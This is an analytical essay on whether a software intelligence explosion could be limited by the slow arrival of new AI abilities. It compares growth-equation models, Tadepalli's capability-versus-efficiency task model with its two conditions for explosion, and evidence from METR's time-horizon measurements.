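# Whether the arrival of new capabilities over time limits a software intelligence explosion

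## What a software intelligence explosion is, and the two ways AI speeds up AI research

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from better software alone, while the amount of computer hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. AI systems do research on software that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. Software here means everything in an AI system except the chips: the learning algorithms, the training data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or work alongside other copies of itself.

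The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sorts the possible feedback loops by what the AI improves. The software loop is the fastest, because training a new leading model takes about three months and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Getting a new chip design into factories and producing enough chips to matter takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. AI will probably also take over software research before chip research, because software research happens entirely on computers and AI companies already hold the data and workflows they would need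 to automate it.

A software intelligence explosion requires the rate of AI progress to keep rising. If AI made research five times faster and the pace then stayed there, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating, so this would not count. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a stricter definition, reserving the term for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Under that definition, self-sustaining acceleration is necessary but not sufficient, because it could be too slow.

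Fixed hardware is still used in three ways, and much confusion in this subject comes from calling them all "compute". Training compute is used to make a model. Inference compute runs the finished model, so it determines how many automated researchers a company can put to work. Experiment compute tests research ideas, often by training small trial models. Better software gets more out of all three. Researchers call the result effective compute, which is the physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it. Effective training compute can differ a lot from effective inference compute.

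### The growth equation

Most models of the loop borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how technology advances:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI technology, $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it improves, $R$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$, usually between zero and one, accounts for duplicated effort. Teams working at the same time will sometimes pursue the same idea, so twice the effort gives less than twice the speed. At $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the effort raises the speed by about 50%.

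The exponent $\beta$ represents ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that some gains come only once. After researchers have removed the duplicated text from their training data, they cannot get that improvement again. If $\beta$ is above zero and the number of human researchers stays constant, the percentage growth rate of $A$ falls as $A$ rises, so progress slows.

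AI changes this by making $R$ depend on $A$. Suppose AI does all of the research, and suppose that doubling the quality of the software lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Then $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises over time if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, and falls if it is smaller. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above one, progress can feed itself. (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter $r$ for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$. That quantity also has its threshold at one, but the two numbers are otherwise not comparable.)

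Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through one case above the threshold and one below it. They ignore duplicated effort and assume that software first doubles one month after AI takes over the research.

If $r = 0.7$, each doubling of software requires $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, doublings of cumulative research, so it needs 2.69 times as much work as the one before. The automated workforce has only doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

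If $r = 3$, each software doubling requires 1.26 times as much work as the last but has twice the workforce, so it takes 63% as long. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Without interruption, the infinite series would finish in about 81 days. Nobody expects that to happen, because software must eventually reach physical limits. The equation is useful for the period before those limits slow progress.

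Even in the slow case, five doublings in 300 days is about a thirtyfold improvement. An $r$ below one rules out acceleration that sustains itself, but a year or two of fast progress is still possible.

Researchers mostly estimate $r$ from history, by comparing how quickly an AI technique became more efficient with how quickly the number of people working on it grew. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found a central value of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 across three fields of AI, but the whole 90% interval lies above one only for language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would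 rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

The data behind this dramatic result are rather thin. The measure of research effort is the number of people who published papers in a field. The measure of progress is usually training efficiency, although the size of an automated workforce depends on inference efficiency. Physical compute also grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimate of $r$ too high for a world with fixed hardware.

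### Models that start from full automation

Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI can do all the work in AI research. Davidson and Houlden ask the same question in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which contains the most detailed simulation of the process. They define full automation as the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which gives it 900 times as much research labour.

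Davidson and Houlden hold experiment compute constant and give it the same weight as labour, so a 30-fold gain in thinking speed raises the pace of software progress by the square root of 30, about 5.5. The 30-fold gain in headcount adds a smaller factor, about 2.8, because it also leads to duplicated effort. Together the two gains make research roughly 15 times faster, rather than 900 times. After comparing this with surveys of AI researchers, they adopt a more cautious initial speed-up of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Whether the pace then rises or falls depends on the returns to research, $r$, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They let $r$ decline as software approaches a ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point.

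They then run the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years of progress do. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates from hardware and software together. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three such years require about six years' worth of software improvement. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

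One step in the derivation of the median of 1.2 bears directly on whether new abilities matter. Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training methods yield more capable models as well as cheaper ones, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger hardware to invent new algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software improves.

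The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 reflects an exchange rate between better researchers and more researchers. If a company uses a twofold saving in training compute to train a stronger model, the exchange rate is the number of times it would have to double the copies of the weaker model to get the same benefit. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. The forecast uses 2. If it had used 1 and kept the later steps in proportion, the median would have been near 0.6, on the other side of the threshold. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption that such an exchange rate exists and is favourable.

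### What a single scale implies

In the growth equation, $R$ is a single number that adds up everyone's research effort without distinguishing who could do what. Tadepalli points out that treating research effort this way implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

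Allowing for duplicated effort raises the number of students needed to match Radford, but the number stays finite. Suppose he achieves as much as a thousand students would if none of their work overlapped. With $\lambda = 0.6$ applied to headcount, matching him takes 100,000 students. Hiring that many people is impractical, but an AI company can run a great many copies of a model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). At half a million tokens per researcher's working day, that is about 20 million researcher-days of work each day. They allow for a factor of ten either way. A workforce of that size could stand in for almost anyone if ability lies on a single scale, but otherwise it amounts to 20 million researchers only if each copy can do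 what a researcher does.

Eth and Davidson explicitly count a gain in what AI can do as a "doubling" of software if it raises the AI's total research output as much as running twice as many copies would. This convention seems reasonable to me once AI can do every research task, because doubling the copies then speeds up every part of the work, so some number of copies is always equivalent to a given improvement.

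The convention does not work before that point. If AI cannot do some necessary task, adding more copies will not get it done. Eth and Davidson concede that their unit of software is "murkier" before full automation. Chan and colleagues have the same difficulty when they treat software progress as a gain in what models can do. They have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

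Ord argues that a model in which $A$ measures computational efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, and leaves out any growth in intelligence. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them smarter. That is right for AI that can already do all the research, but when AI can do only part of it, leaving out abilities can make an explosion look easier than it is.

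### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli replaces the single scale with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and the rest is the human-only share. Efficiency is the useful output AI produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do.

To test whether a new filter for training data produces better models, someone has to write the filter, train small models with and without it, and judge whether the difference in their scores is real or comes from a bug. Suppose AI can write the code and run the trials but cannot make the judgement. If the AI becomes ten times more efficient, the company can prepare ten filters with the inference compute that one used to take, but the same human researcher has to judge all ten sets of results. If the AI instead becomes more capable and can make the judgement itself, the work no longer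 has to wait for that person.

Coding at AI companies has often changed in the second way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that from 2023 to 2025, staff used chatbots to write short snippets of code, which they copied into their text editors. By 2025 and 2026, coding agents could write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files.

Eth and Davidson draw the line between capability and efficiency in a different place from Tadepalli. When a model starts to write better code for the same money, Eth and Davidson count that as a capability improvement, while Tadepalli counts it as efficiency because the AI could already do the task. Tadepalli's usage still assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a single task, but that is easier to accept than assuming they are interchangeable across all of research. Savings in training compute can also lead to either kind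 of improvement. OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made a similar model cheaper to run, while the step to GPT-4 mostly added new abilities.

How much a missing ability matters depends on whether research tasks are complementary, meaning that doing more of one does little to make up for a lack of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, the scarcest tasks limit total output. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and half of all research tasks speed up a hundredfold while the other half stay the same, total research output rises by a factor of 1.98. If the faster half became infinitely fast, output would rise by a factor of 2.

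Eth and Davidson note that when AI can do 95% of the tasks, the human researchers can all move to the remaining 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort as before. The limit set by tasks only humans can do therefore loosens as the share of such tasks shrinks, even before it reaches zero, so the important thing to measure is how fast that share shrinks.

No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers that speed from the time horizon, a statistic from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long a skilled human would need. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. A longer horizon suggests that the model can do more research tasks, provided that length is a fair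 proxy for difficulty. But some short tasks may need an ability the model lacks.

The single-scale models cannot predict what happens if AI becomes superb at most research tasks, and does them at very low cost, but gains some necessary abilities only later. The loop might stall until those abilities arrive, or it might run fast enough on the tasks AI can already do to bring them about. Tadepalli concludes that an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Chan and colleagues think hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly, but their evidence is indirect, and they lack data on which tasks will stay difficult and how much those tasks would constrain progress.

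## A model that separates what AI can do from how cheaply it does it

Tadepalli's conclusion that an explosion needs both capability and efficiency comes from a model that treats research as a large set of tasks divided between people and machines. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this kind of model in 2019 to study how AI might affect economic growth. Tadepalli applies it only to AI research, with inference compute in place of machines.

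### Tasks, researchers and compute

In this model, the tasks in AI research lie along a line from 0 to 1, ordered from easiest to hardest to automate. AI can do every task up to some point α, which is its capability, and none beyond it. The remaining 1 − α is the human-only share. A company has a fixed number of human researchers, L, who can do any task, and a fixed stock of chips running AI. On each task that AI can do, human work and AI work add together.

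How much work the chips do depends on the software. Tadepalli measures this work as effective inference compute, X, in units of human researchers. If X is 100 times L, the AI can supply 100 times as much labour as the entire human staff, but only on tasks it can do. Efficiency gains raise X without any new chips. The model omits training compute and experiment compute, so it covers how far AI labour can replace human labour in research, but not the other ways hardware might hold research back.

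The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. At σ = 0, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, and at higher values, extra work on some tasks partly makes up for a shortage on others.

In this model, a fixed number of people must do the part of the work that AI can't. A missing ability never stops research, because people can do everything.

### How much research the company gets

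The company assigns its people and its compute so as to get the most research done. Because the tasks are complements, it usually does best by spreading the compute evenly over the tasks that AI can do and the researchers evenly over the tasks that AI cannot do. Each automated task then gets X/α of labour, and each human-only task gets L/(1 − α). Combining all the tasks gives research capacity, which is the research effort R in the growth equation:

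$$R = \left(\alpha \left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{-\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{-\rho}\right)^{-1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

At σ = 0.5 this becomes much simpler:

$$R = \frac{1}{\alpha^2/X + (1-\alpha)^2/L}$$

That is the harmonic mean of the labour going into each task, a kind of average that stays close to the smallest values.

Let L = 1, so that the human staff would have a research capacity of 1 without AI. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and X is 100. Each automated task then gets 200 units of labour, each human-only task gets 2, and research capacity is 3.96. If the AI becomes ten times more efficient, each automated task gets 2,000 units, but each human-only task still gets 2, and capacity rises by only about 1%, to 4.00.

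If X instead stays at 100 and capability rises to 90%, each automated task gets less labour than before, 111 units, because the same compute is spread over more tasks. But the researchers have only a tenth of the tasks left, so each of those gets 10 units, and capacity jumps to 55. The same formula gives the values for the other combinations in this table.

| Capability | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | Unlimited X |
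|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | unlimited |

Tadepalli proves that research capacity can never exceed either of two limits. The labour limit is L + X, the total work available from people and AI together. With X at 100, research capacity cannot exceed 101, however capable AI becomes. The company reaches that limit when capability equals X/(L + X), about 99% here. If AI can do more tasks than that, spreading the compute over all of them would leave each with less labour than the human-only tasks get, so some researchers go back to helping with work that AI could do.

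The human bottleneck is the most research the company could do if AI labour were unlimited:

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

At σ = 0.5 and a capability of 50%, this is 4. Researchers can stop doing the automated half of the tasks and double their effort on the other half, and the abundance of automated work contributes another factor of two.

The bottleneck loosens slowly at first. Going from no automation to 50% raises the limit fourfold, going from 50% to 90% raises it another 25-fold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it another hundredfold. Charles Jones (2026) makes the same point about the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth therefore can't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

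Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, has a related result for efficiency in any field of research with a fixed budget. If AI gets 1% better at the tasks it already does, the pace of progress rises by 1% times the share of the budget spent on machines, or 0.3% if that share is 30%. The share shrinks as the machines improve, unless they also take on more tasks. In the worked example with X at 100, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research capacity by 0.01% when AI can do half the tasks and by 0.45% when it can do 90% of them.

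### The two conditions

So far α and X have been free parameters. In a feedback loop they depend on research, so Tadepalli makes both depend on the level of AI technology, A. Effective inference compute is proportional to $A^{\eta}$ and the human-only share equals $A^{-\mu}$, where η and μ are constants. If μ is 0.5, for example, each tenfold improvement in technology cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 3.2, from 100% to 32%, then to 10%, 3.2% and 1%.

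In the growth equation, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. This rate keeps rising only if $R^{\lambda}$ grows faster than $A^{\beta}$.

Research capacity cannot exceed the labour limit, which eventually grows like $A^{\eta}$. It cannot exceed the human bottleneck either, which grows like $A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$. Putting each limit in place of R shows what an explosion requires:

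$$\lambda\eta > \beta \quad \text{(efficiency)}, \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\,\beta \quad \text{(capability)}$$

If either inequality fails, one of the limits grows too slowly and the growth rate cannot keep rising. Tadepalli also proves that when both hold, the growth rate does keep rising. This is because the growth of research capacity is roughly a weighted average of the growth of the two limits, and the weight on the slower one approaches 100%. For example, if X grows much faster, the human-only tasks become so scarce by comparison that they account for nearly all of the constraint on research.

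Each condition is equivalent to a return to research being above one. The efficiency returns, $\lambda\eta/\beta$, are the number of times X doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The single-scale models use the same quantity, which here is applied to inference. The capability returns, $\lambda\mu/((1-\sigma)\beta)$, are the number of times the human bottleneck doubles for the same doubling of effort.

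The capability condition can be met without the human-only share ever reaching zero. At σ = 0.5, the bottleneck doubles whenever that share falls by 29%, so the share only has to fall by more than 29% for each doubling of cumulative research. At σ = 0, it has to fall by more than half.

Meeting both conditions also sends A to infinity at a finite date, so in this model never-ending acceleration and a mathematical singularity always occur together. Ord shows that if technology improved at a speed proportional to $A\log A$, its growth rate would rise forever but A would remain finite at every date. Tadepalli's model excludes this case because every relationship in it is a power of A.

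### Why neither kind of progress is enough alone

If efficiency improves quickly and capability does not, the automated tasks become nearly free, but the company still waits for its researchers to do the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of the total cost, until they determine how fast the whole can grow. In the top row of the table, research capacity never exceeds 4, however efficient the AI becomes. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate falls.

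There is some historical evidence that better machines are not enough if the range of tasks they do stays the same. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving as they did, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. Productivity here means the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and machinery. For the computer industry, with automation frozen in 1987, the estimated loss is at least 20%.

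The exact percentages are unreliable. Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks firms had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". The estimate of 87% also assumes σ = 0.3 and falls to 57% at σ = 0.1. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, at least for the business sector as a whole. So the history is consistent with the argument about bottlenecks, but it is a weak test of it.

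If capability improves quickly but efficiency does not, there is no explosion, because new abilities don't add labour. If the company can run the equivalent of 100 researchers, it still has 100 after they learn to do more tasks. The table shows how much more useful they become, but once they can do every task, improving capability further gains nothing. A fixed number of researchers, whether people or AI, makes slower and slower progress as the problems get harder.

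Jones and Tonetti describe the same dilution in the wider economy. When firms automate more tasks, each automated task gets less machinery and each remaining human task gets more people. An economy can offset this by investing part of its output in more machines. A software intelligence explosion by definition happens without more chips, so efficiency gains, which Tadepalli compares to population growth, are the only way to enlarge the automated workforce.

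Both conditions describe the long run, but a different limit can matter at the start. If a company's AI could supply 1,000 times as much labour as its staff, and σ = 0.5, the human bottleneck is the tighter limit until capability reaches about 97%. Until then, the company would gain far more from new abilities than from cheaper AI, even if slow efficiency progress eventually ends the acceleration. Research at the company could therefore speed up sharply with each new ability without being on course for an explosion.

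### If some research stays human for good

The model assumes that μ is constant, which means that each doubling of technology removes the same fraction of the remaining human-only work. The human-only share therefore keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Tadepalli calls this assumption particularly important for capability, and adopts it partly because the condition for an explosion can then be stated as a speed that researchers can measure today.

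Jones and Tonetti compare three possibilities for the economy. Machines might take over every task by some date. The share of tasks that need people might approach zero without reaching it, as Tadepalli assumes for research. Or machines might never be able to do some tasks, perhaps 5% of them. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These seem remote from AI research, which happens on computers, but some research tasks might also always need people. For example, people might always have to decide what a company should want from its models, or the law might require a person to approve certain experiments.

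If some research work stays human forever, the capability condition fails. Tadepalli does not work out this case, but the formula for the human bottleneck gives the limit on research capacity. If 1% of the work stays human, research capacity can never exceed 10,000 times L at σ = 0.5, or 100 times L at σ = 0. If 5% stays human, the limits are 400 times L and 20 times L.

An endless acceleration is then impossible, but a very large temporary one is not. With λ = 0.6, a 10,000-fold increase in research effort makes progress about 250 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it about 16 times as fast. Ideas then go on getting harder to find while research capacity stays the same, so progress slows again. With β = 0.5, technology could improve by a factor of up to 63,000 at σ = 0.5, or 250 at σ = 0, before its growth rate was back where it started. (These values of λ and β give returns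 of 1.2, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, if each doubling of technology also doubles X.)

Those figures are upper bounds, because they assume that the company reaches its maximum research capacity immediately. If capability and efficiency improve together from a low base, the effect is much smaller. Suppose both have returns of 1.2, σ is 0.5, X starts equal to L, and AI cannot yet do any research tasks. By the time the human-only share reaches its floor of 1%, technology has improved 10,000-fold, but its growth rate has risen by only about 70%. After that the growth rate falls. This is still a big change from a world without AI research, where the growth rate would fall by 99% over the same 10,000-fold improvement with the same staff.

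Whether a permanent remainder matters in practice depends on how small it is and how quickly AI reaches that limit. In theory, any remainder prevents an explosion, even one task in a million, but a limit that distant would make no difference to anyone living through the acceleration. The same is true of the physical limits on software, which would eventually end any explosion. A permanent remainder of 1% could be a similarly distant limit at σ = 0.5, but would be a much nearer one at σ = 0.

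Capability can also fail to keep up even if no task stays human-only forever. Suppose the human-only share falls in proportion to 1/log A. The share approaches zero, so AI eventually learns to do any given task, but each doubling of technology removes a smaller fraction of the remaining work than the last. Eventually that fraction is too small to meet the capability condition. Jones and Tonetti likewise report that when the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero, growth can either explode or stay finite, depending on how the share shrinks. An explosion depends on how fast AI takes over the last few percent of tasks, which nobody has observed yet.

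Past trends may not help much in predicting whether some tasks will stay human. In a simulation that continues the historical pattern of automation, Jones and Tonetti compare a world that eventually automates everything with one where 3% of tasks stay human. The two growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. AI research could be automated much more quickly, but the same difficulty would apply, because a steady decline in the human share of tasks from 50% to 10% looks the same whether or not it will stop at 1%.

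The assumption could also be too pessimistic. If AI eventually does all of the research, the human bottleneck disappears, research capacity is L + X, and only the efficiency condition remains. Tadepalli says the model is unsuited to this case because it always leaves some work to people. The models that start from full automation cover it directly.

The human bottleneck may also be tighter than the model implies, because the model assumes that every researcher can move to whatever tasks are left and do them equally well. If the last 1% of research consists of choosing which directions to pursue, and only one researcher in ten is any good at that, the limit of 10,000 times L becomes 1,000 times L. This is the same objection as the one about first-year students and Alec Radford, applied to the people doing the human-only tasks. A shortage of suitable people lowers the level of research a company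 can reach, but as long as their number stays fixed, it does not change the two conditions, which depend on how fast the limits grow.

### Whether fast automation can overcome the bottlenecks

Aghion, Jones and Jones stressed that bottlenecks could hold back growth even in a highly automated economy, but that growth might explode if AI completely took over the production of both goods and ideas. People often take this as a reason to doubt an explosion, because complete automation sounds very hard to achieve. Tadepalli's capability condition is less demanding. It requires the human-only share to shrink quickly, but not to reach zero.

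Jones and Tonetti's simulations support the same conclusion, although their paper is mainly a case for caution. They call tasks that hold back the whole "weak links" and assume σ = 0.3, which makes weak links matter a great deal. In one of their two scenarios, machines improve relative to people by 3.6% a year, as they have across American business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve by 9.5% a year, as they have in the computer industry.

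In the slower version, economic growth is still only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would have been if growth had stayed constant. In the faster version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Here too, the share of tasks done by people only has to approach zero. The weak links are equally weak in both versions, but the outcomes differ because machines improve, and therefore take over tasks, at different speeds.

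*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about the speed. It models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

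That finding supports the logic of the capability condition, but six years is not a good estimate for a software intelligence explosion. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it skips the stage when missing abilities would most slow software progress. It also lets a growing economy pay for more research, including research outside software. That source of growth is unavailable when hardware and human staff are fixed.

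Jones and Tonetti disagree with Davidson and colleagues more about how fast automation will go, and over what range of work, than about whether bottlenecks exist. A whole economy includes work like teaching kindergarten and installing electrical wiring. AI research has a narrower set of tasks, almost all of them done on a computer, so automation could plausibly go faster there, though not necessarily fast enough for a software intelligence explosion.

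The speed needed depends on σ, and the evidence on σ is poor. Jones and Tonetti take their value of 0.3 from studies of how easily firms replace labour with machinery. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if computers cannot make up for everything else that production needs. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy, because nobody has measured σ for human and AI labour in AI research.

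The difference between σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.61 is large here. Each time the human-only share halves, the human bottleneck rises 5.9-fold at σ = 0.61 but only 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. Lowering σ from 0.61 to 0.3 cuts the capability returns by 44%, whatever the speed of automation. A human-only share shrinking twice as fast as an explosion requires at σ = 0.61 would be shrinking only just fast enough at σ = 0.3.

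## How fast the share of research tasks AI can do has grown

Anthropic has come closest to directly measuring the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic's staff sorted the company's model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the working time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. But Anthropic published only the totals, so Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, along with data on how long tasks take, to estimate how much the human-only share shrinks as the horizon lengthens.

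### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, in which researchers give the same tasks to people and AI agents and record how long the people take and how often each agent succeeds. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, the version Tadepalli uses, which has 228 tasks. Some take people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A typical one-hour task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

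The people are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR pays them bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model succeeds at a task of length $t$, $h$ is its time horizon (the task length at which $p$ is one half), and $b$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their time horizon. If the factor is five, $b$ is about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon then fails about one in eight 12-minute tasks and completes about one in eight 20-hour tasks.

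### How fast the horizon has grown

On Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, although the figures for models before 2023 come from the older version of the test. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days since 2024. Tadepalli uses 131 days because it better matches the period in which companies have applied leading models to research. Doubling every 131 days is about a sevenfold increase each year, compared with a 3.6-fold increase for the 196-day trend.

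The measured growth rate depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. With the older set of tasks, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend became steeper even though the models were the same.

The horizons of the newest models are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. In a March analysis of its statistics, METR (2026) found that leaving out the tasks it had made public would cut the estimate to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. No task is longer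 than 30 hours, and people have been timed completing only five of the 31 tasks that are eight hours or longer. Since May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Tadepalli needs only the growth rate, which is more certain than the horizons themselves. If tasks of some length happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the trend hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, those tasks would look shorter than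 they are, and real progress would have been faster than the trend shows. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a different set of tasks, though it relied on language models to estimate the human times.

Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from crossing this range. But growth doesn't seem to have slowed afterwards. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of two hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours ten months later. That is one doubling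 about every four months, close to the 131-day trend, though two models with such wide error margins aren't enough to be sure.

METR updated its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. Tadepalli's calculation, from October, does not use the new tasks.

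### From a longer horizon to a smaller human-only share

Tadepalli orders research tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He weights each task by its length, so a ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. The human-only share is then the share of all working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon.

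How fast this share falls depends on how common very long tasks are. Tadepalli assumes that above some length $h_0$ the distribution has a Pareto tail, which means that every doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining hours:

$$1-\alpha = S_0\left(\frac{h}{h_0}\right)^{-k}$$

$S_0$ is the share of hours spent on tasks longer than $h_0$, and $k$ is the tail index. A higher $k$ means very long tasks are rarer. At Tadepalli's baseline of 1.31, AI takes over 60% of the remaining human-only work each time the horizon doubles.

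Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in the data behind this estimate, so a model with a four-hour horizon would leave that share of the work to people. The formula gives a share of 30% for an eight-hour horizon, 12% for 16 hours, and 5% for 32 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the share left to people falls by about 92% a year.

The tail index rests on very little data. Tadepalli uses the 96 tasks in METR's suite that take longer than a minute and that people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of them take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. In a true Pareto tail, the starting point of the fit would make little difference, but here the index drops from 1.31 when the fit starts at four hours to 0.73 at two hours and 0.52 at one hour.

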